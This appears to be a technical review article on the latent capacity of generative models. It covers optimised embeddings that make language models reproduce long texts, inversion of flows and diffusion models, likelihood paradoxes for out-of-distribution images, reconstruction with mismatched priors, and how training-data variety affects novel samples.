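New fan fiction was no harder than old books, so the models were not just reproducing memorised texts. The last two columns help to explain why random words were harder. Information gain is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. A gain of 4,541 bits means that the vector makes the text 2⁴⁵⁴¹ times more probable. For the Llama models, the gain is nearly the same for books and for random words. A vector seems to supply a roughly fixed number of bits, which can encode a longer passage of ordinary prose than of random words because the model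 can predict much of the prose without the vector.

Comparing token counts makes the vector look more compact than it is. At 16 bits per number, the vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes 65,536 bits to store, more than the 1,568 tokens take as plain text. The model uses only about 1.2 bits of information per number.

Latent dimension alone doesn't determine the result. Kuratov and colleagues tested six models that all use 2,048 numbers per token, and the longest book passage each could reproduce ranged from 128 to 512 tokens. They suspect that better training lets a model use more of its input. The models differ in training data, amount of training and architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the variety of the data matters.

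Adding more vectors is a cleaner test of dimension than W+ or surgery, because each new vector enters the model in the same way as the first and skips no part of it. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one. Pythia-160M went from 80 tokens with one vector to 2,016 with 32, close to the longest text it can handle. The growth is nearly proportional to the number of vectors, as expected from the information count if each coordinate carries a fixed number of bits.

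### The last one per cent

These token counts may not hold when the model generates freely, because Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token after seeing the correct text up to that point. In free generation, the model sees its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token, which leads the rest of the generated text away from the target. For texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B had a teacher-forced accuracy above 99.7% in two sets of runs. In free generation, its average accuracy was 40% in one set and 1% in the other.

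They fix this by building the text up gradually. The search first finds a vector that produces the first token, then adjusts it to produce the first two, and continues adding tokens until it can no longer get every one right within a fixed number of steps. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens of book text exactly in free generation, so the original result needs only a modest correction. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also reports exact reproduction from a single optimised embedding.

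Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, avoid teacher forcing. Their model receives one learned vector followed by many copies of a second, and outputs the whole text at once without any of the text in its input. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of ordinary text and 512 tokens of random words this way, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. Text that the model had generated was no easier to reproduce than books or fan fiction. The method needed two different vectors, because copies of a single vector failed even on two-token texts.

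All these lengths are lower bounds, because a better search may find longer ones. When Tarasov and colleagues changed only the size of the optimiser's steps, the average for Pythia-1.4B rose from 188 tokens to 558. For SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model, writing the vector as a learned combination of 256 numbers raised the average from 335 tokens to 957. This made the search easier but restricted it little, because the search could also adjust how the 256 numbers were combined.

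The average fell to 9 tokens when the researchers fixed the combination in advance, using one learned from other texts, and left only the 256 numbers free. An eighth of the free numbers gave about a fortieth of the text. This drop may overstate the effect of dimension, because the researchers tested only one fixed combination, and it may have been a poor choice for new texts.

They also gave each layer of the model its own learned vector, much as W+ does for StyleGAN. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, this used 16 times as many learned numbers and increased the length of the text about tenfold, from about 400 tokens to 4,096.

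Capacity also depends on network depth. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly and repeated the search. With an input vector of the same size throughout, the capacity of Llama-3.1-8B was 97 tokens with one layer, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. They conclude that capacity always rises with depth, but SmolLM2-1.7B is an exception in their results, with a capacity of 455 tokens with eight layers and 335 with all 24. The brief retraining may have helped the shortened version.

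### What the vectors contain

As in StyleGAN, many different inputs give the same output. Kuratov and colleagues found that two vectors for the same text could be almost as different from each other as vectors for different texts, and that points on the straight line between them produced errors. In their own setup, Mezentsev and Oseledets connected such inputs with curved paths along which the text stayed largely correct. The inputs that produce a given text may therefore form connected regions with complicated shapes.

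The vectors also disrupt the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues placed an optimised vector in front of ordinary test questions, with the original text still present. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to about 41% (guessing would score 25%). On a test that required a written answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Blocking the first several layers from reading the vector restored the HellaSwag score but also stopped the model from reproducing the text. The vector seems to steer the model through a particular sequence of tokens without giving it a summary it can use for anything else.

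In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko (2026) tried to make the two input vectors better reflect the text's meaning. Pulling a vector towards a standard semantic embedding of the text made the reproduction much less accurate, similar to the trade-off between accuracy and editability in StyleGAN. A looser constraint, which only required texts with similar meanings to have similarly related vectors, did not reduce accuracy.

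Finding these vectors usually takes thousands of steps, but a model can learn to do it faster for short texts. *GradMem* (2026) trains add-on weights that help with the search and removes them before the model reads the result. After two search steps, Llama-3.2-3B could reproduce 32 tokens from one vector with 99% accuracy. A chatbot user can't enter such a vector because a chat window accepts only text, and each token has a fixed embedding.

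## Models whose latent space is as large as the image

Removing a GAN's early blocks gives it a large input, but the generator stops producing sensible random samples. Flows and diffusion models train with an input as large as the image and can still produce sensible random samples. A flow can produce every image by construction, and a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler can produce almost every one. Whether a model can produce an image therefore no longer distinguishes a face from a galaxy. The influence of the training data has to show up instead in where the latent vectors of out-of-distribution images lie and in what the model fills in when part of the target is missing.

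### A flow trained on faces

Asim and colleagues trained Glow, a flow model, on CelebA faces at 64×64 pixels, which gives it 12,288 latent dimensions. They also trained a DCGAN with 100 latent dimensions on the same kind of pictures and compared the two at compressed sensing. The test images were held-out CelebA faces and faces from FFHQ, a collection from the photo site Flickr. They used FFHQ for features rare in CelebA, such as beards, glasses, darker skin and older age. A second comparison at 128×128 pixels set a Glow with 49,152 latent dimensions against a stronger GAN with 512.

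The PSNR of both GANs soon stopped rising as measurements were added, because neither GAN could generate the target images exactly. Glow's PSNR kept rising and was higher than theirs on both sets of faces over a wide range of measurement counts. In one example, the DCGAN removed a man's glasses and beard, while Glow reproduced them. The larger GAN failed completely on darker skin and accessories. In a separate test on noisy CelebA faces, Glow beat BM3D, a standard noise-removal algorithm, by almost 2 dB.

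Glow was also much bigger, with 26 million weights against the DCGAN's 3.6 million. The Deep Decoder, an untrained network whose weights the researchers fitted to each picture, is a more useful comparison. Glow beat it on CelebA faces, but on FFHQ faces Glow did about as well or better only when there were enough measurements. Much of Glow's lead over the GANs on unfamiliar faces may therefore come from its unrestricted range rather than from what it learned about faces.

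Asim and colleagues also tested the face flow on pictures of a car, a house door and butterfly wings. With 2,500 measurements, about a fifth of the number of values in the image, it reconstructed them well and did better than Lasso. But when they hid part of such a picture and used the flow to fill it in, the results got worse the less the subject resembled a face. According to them, most wrong answers in compressed sensing look like static, so the flow only has to assign a higher likelihood to a car than to static. Filling a hole is harder because the flow has to assign a higher likelihood to the right part of the car than to every other plausible patch.

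The proof that every image is reachable was also hard to apply in practice. The latent vectors of semantically unrelated pictures are very improbable under the prior, and the network had never processed such vectors in training. Its outputs sometimes grew without limit during the search. The larger flow needed its internal values clipped and a small constant added to some layers to prevent division by zero.

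### Each measurement adds a dimension

When the latent vector z has 12,288 entries and there are only 2,500 measurements, infinitely many values of z fit the measurements exactly, and nearly all of them are useless. Asim and colleagues got their best results by starting the search at z = 0, with no penalty on unlikely values of z. From there, gradient descent changes z only as much as needed to fit the measurements. For a linear generator, it ends at the shortest z that fits them, which is also the most probable.

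They analyse this linear case in a theorem. Let G be an invertible matrix with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_n, which measure how strongly each of n perpendicular latent directions affects the image. If the target is a random sample from the model and there are m random measurements without noise, the expected squared error of the most probable solution satisfies

Σ_{i>m} sᵢ² ≤ error ≤ m · Σ_{i>m−2} sᵢ²

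The left side is the error of the best possible m-dimensional model. A generator with k latent dimensions has an error of at least Σ_{i>k} sᵢ², however many measurements there are, but an invertible generator has no such lower bound.

The factor m makes the upper bound almost useless for thousands of measurements. A different choice in the same proof gives a much tighter bound of about twice the error of the best model with m/2 dimensions. For example, if sᵢ² falls as 1/i² and there are 2,500 measurements, the invertible model misses between 0.02% and 0.09% of the image's energy, while a 100-dimensional model misses at least 0.6%.

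The training data affect the strength of each direction. Directions that matter for faces have large singular values, and the search uses them first. The theorem averages over images from the model's own distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a butterfly wing, though butterfly wings, like faces, consist of smooth areas and edges.

In *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction*, Kelkar, Bhadra and Anastasio (2020) measured how unequally a trained flow's latent numbers contribute to its output. They kept only some of each test image's latent numbers and compared the output with the original. Over 500 images, the root-mean-square error was 0.009 when they kept half the numbers and 0.052 when they kept 3%. So a flow's effective latent dimension for familiar images can be far below its nominal one. They work on medical scans, where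 they also see a drawback in a model that can represent any image. It constrains the answer less, so the reconstruction can contain noise or invented features.

### Dense regions that produce no samples

The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives photographed house numbers a higher density than its own training pictures, yet its samples don't look like house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, scored 2.958 bits per dimension on held-out clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits (fewer bits mean a higher density). VAEs and PixelCNN, which generates an image pixel by pixel, showed the same pattern. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density.

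A flow computes an image's density by multiplying the prior's density at its latent vector by a volume factor. This factor is large where the generator squeezes a region of latent space into a small region of image space. The house numbers' high density came from this factor. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow whose volume factor was the same everywhere, the house numbers still had higher density. Averaging five separately trained models did not help either.

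They attribute the constant-volume flow's result to variance. House numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they sit nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is higher. As this explanation predicts, the density of existing pictures rose when the researchers moved the pixels towards grey.

Variance correctly predicts that house numbers will get a higher density than CIFAR-10, but it probably doesn't explain the full gap. Under a single round Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, the published variances would give house numbers an advantage of about 0.13 bits per dimension, compared with 1.08 for the ordinary Glow. Smoothness is a likely source of the rest, since an image of one flat colour scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, a much higher density than any of the datasets received.

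None of this explains why samples avoid such a dense region. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trace it to the number of directions in which the density spreads out. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability in a cluster of familiar images and a tiny share δ in a distant cluster of foreign ones. Each cluster has width σ in some directions and a much smaller width ε in all the others. If the familiar cluster is wide in d₁ directions and the foreign one in d₂, the density at the centre of the foreign cluster is higher by a factor of about

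δ · (σ/ε)^(d₁ − d₂)

With σ/ε = 100 and 20 fewer wide directions, that factor is 10⁴⁰δ. The foreign cluster could then receive one sample in 10³⁰ and still be ten billion times denser. Flat-colour images are an extreme case because they vary in only three ways.

The formula also explains why the pattern runs only one way. If the foreign images vary in more directions than the familiar ones, they can have a high density only if their total probability is also high, and the model would then generate them.

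To test this, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the number of wide directions around each image, its local intrinsic dimension. In a flow, they counted how many independent small changes to the latent vector alter the output by more than a threshold. They then classified an image as familiar only if both its density and its local dimension were high. The scores below are areas under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing:

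| Training set | Foreign images | Flow, density alone | Flow, density and dimension | Diffusion, density alone | Diffusion, density and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

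The combined scores are slightly inflated because they use the pair of thresholds that worked best in hindsight. Even so, the jump from 0.06 to 0.94 is hard to explain unless the model's density is narrower around house numbers. This explanation fits faces much less well. Nobody has measured the probability of the foreign region, because no sample has landed in it.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

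Finding the latent vector for a given image also takes no search in a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler. Let α fall from 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. At noise level α, the network receives the noisy image x and predicts the noise e in it. That prediction implies a clean image:

x̂ = (x − √(1 − α) · e) / √α

The sampler then mixes x̂ with the same predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level α′:

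x′ = √α′ · x̂ + √(1 − α′) · e

Generation repeats this until no noise is left. Inversion starts from a real image and applies the same formula with the noise level increasing, which produces a latent vector. If the steps are small, the network predicts nearly the same e in both directions, so generating from that vector retraces the steps back to the image.

In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a model trained only on 256×256 photographs of dogs to reproduce images of human faces, churches, bedrooms, galaxies and simulated dust clouds. The average absolute pixel error was 0.073 for dogs and ranged from 0.067 for galaxies to 0.077 across the other categories. A set of GAN encoders, tested on the faces they were built for, had errors from 0.062 to 0.092.

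Zhu and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that the dog model already has enough representational ability for any image. To retrace a path, the network's predictions must be consistent, but they needn't be good. A network that always predicted e = 0 would only rescale the image on the way up and undo that on the way down, with no error. The nearly equal errors for dogs and galaxies suggest that the error comes mostly from the finite number of steps (60 in these experiments) and hardly depends on how familiar the images are.

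The useless network would fail in a different way, because its latent vectors would be faint copies of the images rather than noise. The model trained on dog images turns even a church image into something close to Gaussian noise, although faint traces of the original remain.

### Where the foreign latent vectors lie

These latent vectors have 196,608 coordinates. Two independent draws from the prior would be about 627 apart and nearly perpendicular. The inverted images come close to that, with typical distances of 607 for dogs and 609 to 612 for the foreign subjects, and angles of 88 to 90 degrees. Checking only distances and angles would therefore reveal little wrong with them.

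The centres of the clouds differ, however. Zhu and colleagues measured how far each foreign cloud's centre lies from that of the dogs, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of latent vector apart:

| Foreign images | Distance between centres | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 26.0 | 0.99 |
| Churches | 33.2 | 0.99 |
| Human faces | 33.3 | 0.97 |
| Galaxies | 54.7 | 1.00 |
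| Dust clouds | 60.8 | 1.00 |

Two clouds whose centres are 26 apart barely overlap along the line between those centres, because the standard deviation in each direction is only about 1. The points are 610 apart because their separation is spread over nearly 200,000 directions.

Sampling noise somewhat inflates the distances. If each centre is an average of 1,000 vectors, the centres of two samples from the same Gaussian would be about 20 apart by chance. Subtracting 20² from each squared distance and taking the square root leaves about 17 for bedrooms and 27 for churches. A gap of 17 is still large enough that, if the dog cloud is centred on the prior, a random draw has less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of falling nearer to the bedrooms' centre. The classifier is better evidence than the distances, because Zhu and colleagues tested it on vectors that it had not trained on.

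A public service could therefore use a direction like the line between the centres to screen its inputs. Finding that direction requires examples of what to exclude, and the result applies only to latent vectors that come from inversion. An attacker who penalized that direction while searching for an input might well find one that passes the screen.

### Mode interference

Noise also easily disrupts the latent vector of an image from outside the training domain. Zhu and colleagues started from the inverted latent of a human face and made the sampler add fresh noise at each step, in increasing amounts. The output gradually turned into a dog. They call this mode interference, meaning that the output reverts to the model's original training domain.

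The way inversion works suggests a reason. With a deterministic sampler, the network's bad predictions do no harm because the errors made during inversion cancel those made during generation. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise, which erases some of the latent vector's information about the face, and the network replaces that information with predictions learned from images of dogs.

Careless sampling can also make the dog model produce dogs when the aim is to generate new faces. Zhu and colleagues inverted 1,000 faces, fitted a Gaussian to their latent vectors and drew from it, and many of the draws gave dogs. A thousand examples are far too few to determine how 196,608 coordinates vary together, and the fit treated the coordinates as independent. The fitted Gaussian therefore has roughly the right centre, but its draws lack the finer pattern that makes a face.

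They got better results by staying close to known examples. Their method moves from the latent vector of a real foreign image towards a draw from the fitted Gaussian, along an arc that keeps the vector's length about right. It then rejects any candidate whose distances and angles to the other examples are atypical, which removes about 84% of them. They also stop the inversion at around step 800 of 1,000, before the image has become pure noise. Nearer to pure noise, the foreign latents are easier to imitate, but more of the outputs turn into dogs.

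Subjects that differ more from dogs were easier to generate this way, because their latent vectors lie further from those of dogs. The reverse happens when someone retrains a model on new images. For natural images, the results had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 63 to 78, where lower is better. Two methods that edit existing pictures using a text-and-image model scored 59 to 74. Astrophysicists rated the generated galaxies 2.9 out of 5 and the dust clouds 1.5.

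As in a latent search, the foreign content comes from outside the model, here from the 1,000 examples.

### Recovering a face with a model of bedrooms

Inversion gives the model the whole target, but in most practical uses the model gets only part of it and has to supply the rest. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how much training on the wrong subject matters in those cases.

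The researchers used diffusion models of faces, bedrooms and churches at 256×256 pixels, and cut the sampler to three steps. On its own, such a sampler produces only blurred sketches, but three steps are few enough to backpropagate through the whole process. They then searched for the starting noise whose output best matches the known part of the target. They kept the noise vector at its usual length, and set aside some of the known values to detect when the search began to fit the measurement noise.

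In the main test, they hid 70% of the pixels at random. A search with the bedroom model starts from something like a bedroom, with straight edges and boxy shapes, and ends at a recognisable face. The scores are averages over 100 images, in decibels. The first column comes from a different method that searches the inputs of a network with random weights:

| Target | Untrained network | Face model | Bedroom model | Church model |
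|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 29.09 | 33.78 | 32.76 | 32.62 |
| Bedrooms | 25.41 | 27.78 | 28.88 | 28.66 |
| Churches | 22.79 | 23.56 | 24.22 | 24.93 |

The matched model always scores highest, but by only 0.2 to 1.4 dB. DPS, a widely used method, scored 31.98 on faces, 27.97 on bedrooms and 24.15 on churches with a matched model and all 1,000 steps. The bedroom model scored higher than DPS on faces. Jia and colleagues don't conclude from this that mismatched models are better, because DPS is only one of many methods. Another, DAPS, scored 32.35 on faces.

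A trained model's gain over the untrained network is only a rough measure of what training contributes, because the untrained network also has a different design. On faces, the bedroom model achieves 78% of the face model's gain in decibels. On churches, the face model achieves only 36% of the possible gain. These results suggest that most of the useful knowledge is often general. The face model may transfer worst because its training set is the least varied or because faces resemble buildings least, and three training sets are too few to separate these explanations.

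A mismatch between the model and the image also degrades the result more than pixel error indicates. On LPIPS, a perceptual distance where lower is better, church images scored 0.23 with the model trained on churches and 0.36 with the model trained on faces.

The effect of using the wrong model also depends on the reconstruction method. On a harder task, undoing a nonlinear blur, using the wrong model lowered DPS's results on faces by 1.3 to 2.5 dB but lowered the latent search's by only about 0.5 dB. Mode interference may be part of the reason, because DPS runs the full sampling process and relies on the network's predictions throughout.

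### When the measurements outweigh the model

Jia and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the training subject matters so little. They assume a list of M candidate images and describe a model as a mixture of M equally wide Gaussians, one around each candidate. Models trained on different subjects have the same candidates but different weights. Each candidate's score measures how badly it fits the m measured numbers, relative to the noise.

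The theorem has two further assumptions. No candidate's weight is more than C times another's, and the best-fitting candidate beats the runner-up by at least δ₀ per measurement. Then the probability that the model, given the measurements, picks any candidate other than the best-fitting one is at most

C · M · exp(−δ₀m)

The training subject affects only C, which the exponential factor soon outweighs as the number of measurements, m, grows. Hiding 70% of a 256×256 colour image leaves about 59,000 measurements. With δ₀ = 0.1, for illustration, the exponential factor is e⁻⁵⁹⁰⁰, so a model could favour bedrooms over faces by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰⁰ and the result would still be the face. If the measurements are instead a 16×16 thumbnail of the image, m is 768 and the factor shrinks only to e⁻⁷⁷.

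The result depends heavily on the shared list, which guarantees that the bedroom model has the right face among its candidates. That is the surprising part of the experiment. A large latent space makes it plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The researchers checked the second assumption by comparing photographs with the same 70% of pixels hidden. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the squared error of the second-best match exceeded that of the best by 0.22 to 0.28 on average, and always by at least 0.09. But the best match in this check is the photograph itself, and the second-best is a different photograph. A generator can also produce slight variations of the target that fit almost as well. The theorem can treat these variations as part of the same cloud, so it explains why the search ends near the right face better than it explains how sharp that face is.

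It also doesn't explain how the model fills in the hidden pixels, which Jia and colleagues attribute to local structure. They measured the correlation between pixel values at different distances in random samples from the face and bedroom models, using 3 and 20 sampling steps. At a distance of one pixel, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.98 in all four cases. It was 0.74 to 0.81 at 8 pixels and 0.27 to 0.35 at 32 pixels. When three pixels in ten are visible, nearly every hidden pixel has a visible neighbour, and a bedroom model has learned about as much as a face model about how neighbouring pixels relate.

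They also report a correlation of 0.9987 between two of these curves, but any two curves that fall smoothly will correlate strongly. The values themselves are better evidence, and it would help to know the same values for an untrained network.

Results on scientific images also support the idea, since these images may share less local structure. Jia and colleagues reconstructed images of black holes with a model trained for a different physical problem. Reconstruction quality was 4 to 8 dB lower than with a matching model, depending on the method, a much larger drop than for photographs.

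### Holes and thumbnails

The wrong training data become obvious when the missing part is large and in one piece. Jia and colleagues cut a square out of pictures of churches and filled it with three-step models of churches and of faces:

| Side of the square, relative to the picture | Share of pixels hidden | Church model (dB) | Face model (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 25.28 | 22.42 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 22.31 | 19.20 |
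| 0.5 | 25% | 19.09 | 16.81 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 17.27 | 15.35 |

The face model scores 2.9 dB below the church model when a compact hole hides 9% of the picture, but only 1.4 dB below it when 70% of the pixels are hidden at random. The face model filled the larger holes with what looked like part of a face. The gap between the models narrows again for the biggest holes, probably because the visible pixels no longer give the church model enough information to recover the missing part, and a plausible church that differs from the real one also scores badly.

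Enlarging a picture 16-fold in each direction gives similar results. All the methods do badly on pixel error, and when the face model enlarges churches, face-like structures start to appear in them. At 4-fold enlargement, which leaves 12,288 measured values, the mismatch worsened the result by at most 1.2 dB for any subject.

The butterfly wings in the flow model trained on faces behaved the same way. In both kinds of model, the content of the training set has little effect on what a search guided by plenty of information can produce, and mostly determines what appears where the search has no such guidance.

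### The autoencoder in latent diffusion

In latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, inversion and latent search work on the compressed latents as they do on pixels, but the results must still pass through a lossy decoder. In *Training-Free Inpainting Across Domains with a Frozen Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Wang and Yuan (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose latent has 4×64×64 numbers, to fill holes in pictures of animals, faces and places. They tuned their method only on faces, and it worked on the other two sets without changes. At every step, they reset the part of the latent that corresponds to the visible area, but the decoder still doesn't restore the visible pixels exactly, because each output pixel depends on more than one position in the latent. They therefore pasted the original pixels back at the end.

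Photographs of animals and places are familiar to a model trained on a huge collection of web images, so this experiment doesn't test the decoder on unfamiliar material. Jia and colleagues also tried few-step versions of two latent diffusion models on ImageNet pictures. The models scored 26.8 and 28.4 dB at filling in missing pixels, against 28.2 dB for DPS. These scores reflect errors from both the decoder and the search, and ImageNet also consists of ordinary photographs.

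The arithmetic for a linear generator gives a rough idea of which images the decoder should reproduce poorly. A linear autoencoder would lose 98% of the energy of static at a compression ratio of 48, and 92% at the newer ratio of 12. It would lose much less of a smooth picture, whatever the subject. If trained autoencoders behave similarly, they should reproduce an unfamiliar animal almost intact but degrade small print or the fine speckle of a scientific image, even if the diffusion stage made no errors.

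## Experiments that sample at random and count what is new

When researchers sample a generator's inputs at random instead of searching for inputs that produce a target, anything new in the output has to come from the model. New samples are hard to find among thousands of ordinary ones, so researchers usually withhold something from the training set, such as a class of symbols or certain combinations of shape and colour, and use a classifier to look for it in the samples.

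### Letters from models trained on digits

In *Digits that are not* (2016), Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl tried to generate symbols that could be digits in an imaginary culture but are not digits in ours. To measure this kind of novelty, they trained nearly 1,000 autoencoders and GANs with varied settings on MNIST digits and checked 1,000 samples from each for letters (*Out-of-class novelty generation*, Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçı, 2016).

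The GAN samples came from random latent vectors. A plain autoencoder has no prior to draw from, so the researchers gave it a random image and fed its output back in 100 times. By then, the images from most models had stopped changing.

A classifier trained only on letters has to label every image as a letter, and it labelled many 6s as b. Cherti and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on digits and letters together. Their main score, the out-of-class count, averages the share of samples that this classifier labels as a letter with a probability above 95% and a measure of how evenly the samples cover the alphabet.

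As written, the formula's evenness term uses the most likely letter for every sample, even when the classifier labels the sample a digit. A model that drew only digits could score 0.35 if it drew all ten equally often and each digit resembled a different letter, so the score is not a percentage of letters.

The researchers also looked at the samples. For each score, they took the ten best autoencoders and the ten best GANs, viewed each model's 15 most convincing examples of every letter, and judged what the model was producing:

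| Score used to choose the 20 models | Letters | Digits | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class count | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Average probability of the likeliest letter, combined with evenness | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Estimated likelihood of held-out digits | 0 | 17 | 3 |

Some models trained only on digits produce recognisable letters without a target. But the researchers picked these models out of nearly 1,000 because they scored well on letters, and then viewed only the most letter-like samples from each, at most 390. Most of the samples were neither digits nor letters. Every model was trained on the same digits, so the experiment can show that a model's settings affect novelty, but not whether the variety of the training data does.

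Slides for Cherti's 2018 thesis defence report later tests of restrictions on a single autoencoder design. Sparser codes, more noise in training and a lower-capacity bottleneck (the narrow layer between encoder and decoder) all reduced novelty, though the slides don't include effect sizes. More capacity can't help indefinitely, because an autoencoder that could copy any input would return the random pixels it started from.

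Issenhuth and colleagues found the opposite in GANs, where a larger latent dimension reduced the share of stray samples. The prior probably explains the difference, since a plain autoencoder is never trained on the random images that sampling starts from.

It is debatable whether letters are really foreign to a model of digits. Cherti interprets them as new combinations of familiar pen strokes, and notes that random strokes give new symbols, whereas random pixels give only static. A face would be more foreign, and nothing in these experiments suggests that sampling a digit model at random would produce one.

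### Covering every digit lets in other symbols

Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, asked whether a model can learn all the digits and nothing else. They trained 187 convolutional autoencoders on MNIST, with 1 to 6 encoder layers, 2 to 128 bottleneck feature maps, and various levels of sparsity and noise.

Each model then received real images to copy. The in-class rate is the share of held-out digits that the model reproduces. The out-of-class rate is the share that it reproduces from a set of 91,853 handwritten mathematical symbols, none of which were in its training data. The first model to reproduce 99.5% of the digits also reproduced about 30% of the symbols. The first to fail to reproduce 95% of the symbols reproduced only about 60% of the digits. The best compromise had an in-class rate of 95% and an out-of-class rate of about 10%.

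These rates measure reachability, because each image serves as a target. To relate the rates to sampling, Kégl and colleagues also generated images from random pixels. Models with high rates for both digits and symbols produced mostly spurious symbols, while models with low rates produced mostly digits, with visibly less variety than MNIST. This evidence comes from panels of example images rather than counts.

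The test is also lenient. An image counts as reproduced if the absolute errors of its 784 pixels add up to less than 50, while the pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to only about 100. A stricter threshold would lower both rates. However, a classifier still recognised most of the copies as symbols, so the symbols had not simply turned into digits.

All 187 models showed the trade-off. This doesn't prove that every model would, and Kégl and colleagues say the result needs confirming on other kinds of model. They also varied the bottleneck together with depth, sparsity and noise without separating their effects, so it is unclear whether latent dimension is the cause.

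### Values between the training values

In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) varied the diversity of the training data for GANs and VAEs to see what effect it had. They used simple images whose features they could set and measure.

The first experiments each tested a single feature. When every training image contained exactly six dots, the generated images contained four to nine, even though each training set had at least 100,000 images. In another test, the training images showed discs that were either 30% or 40% red. The models most often produced discs that were 35% red, a value that never occurred in training. When the two training values were 30% and 90%, the outputs stayed near those values.

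When clusters are this close together, stray samples between them can be the most common output. This novelty is modest, since the models filled in or slightly extended the range of their training data.

### From copying to recombining

The discs varied in size, horizontal position, vertical position and share of red. These features allow about 2,000 combinations, and Zhao and colleagues put between 10 and 400 of them in the training set. Another dataset showed three handwritten digits side by side, which gives 1,000 combinations, and its training set included 10 to 160 of them.

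When trained on 10 to 20 combinations, GANs and VAEs reproduced them almost exactly and generated hardly any others. With around 100, they generated a significant number of new combinations, and the share of new ones rose as the number of training combinations increased. They still produced nearly all the training combinations.

That share counts distinct combinations, not samples. A new combination counts if it appears at least a tenth as often as each training combination does in the training set. A model trained on 100 combinations could therefore produce those and 100 new ones, making half of its combinations new, even if the new ones appeared in only 10% of its samples.

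A test on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, shows more clearly how often new combinations appear. Each scene had two objects, and in the training data one pair of shapes appeared in only about a quarter of the possible colour pairs. With 4 shape pairs and 4 colour pairs, or 16 combinations, the models rarely or never generated that shape pair in a new colouring. With 9 of each, or 81 combinations, they generated the pair in all the colourings almost equally often. The shape pair as a whole was about as common as in the training data, so the new colourings replaced some of the old ones.

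Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of quantity separately from variety. Halving or doubling the number of training images while keeping the same combinations made no difference, and neither did enlarging the network from 3 million to 24 million weights. These experiments give much stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits, because their images differ only in which combinations they show.

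Drawing more combinations at random from a fixed grid also packs them closer together. Each disc combination has 24 neighbours that differ from it in a single feature. On average, a new combination has 0.24 of these neighbours in a training set of 20 combinations and 1.2 in a training set of 100. The switch may therefore depend on having a near neighbour in the training data rather than on the number of combinations itself, with 100 combinations being roughly enough on grids of this size.

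### New combinations on request

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested the role of neighbours more directly, using diffusion models that receive a label for each property of the picture. Because of the labels, the experiment tests whether a model can produce a combination of properties when asked, not how often it does so unprompted.

Each picture showed a circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small, giving eight combinations. The 5,000 training images covered only four: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. Of the other four combinations, three are one change away from the nearest training example, and small blue triangles are two changes away. Classifiers for shape, colour and size checked 50 images per label after every pass through the training data.

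The model got rough shapes and sizes right by the 4th pass, but objects that should have been blue were still mostly red at the 10th. It learned to produce the three nearer new combinations on request at around the 20th pass and the fourth, small blue triangles, at around the 40th.

The last combination appeared suddenly, and Okawa and colleagues explain this by multiplication. A small blue triangle is right only if all three properties are right. If each is right half the time, the whole is right one time in eight, and at 90% each it is right 73% of the time. Suppose a model has a chance p of learning each ability in any one step, independently of the others. The probability that it has learned all n abilities after t steps is

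(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, a single ability takes 22 steps to reach a probability of 90%, a combination of three takes 32 and a combination of ten takes 44. In this simple model, combinations of many properties don't arrive much later than single ones.

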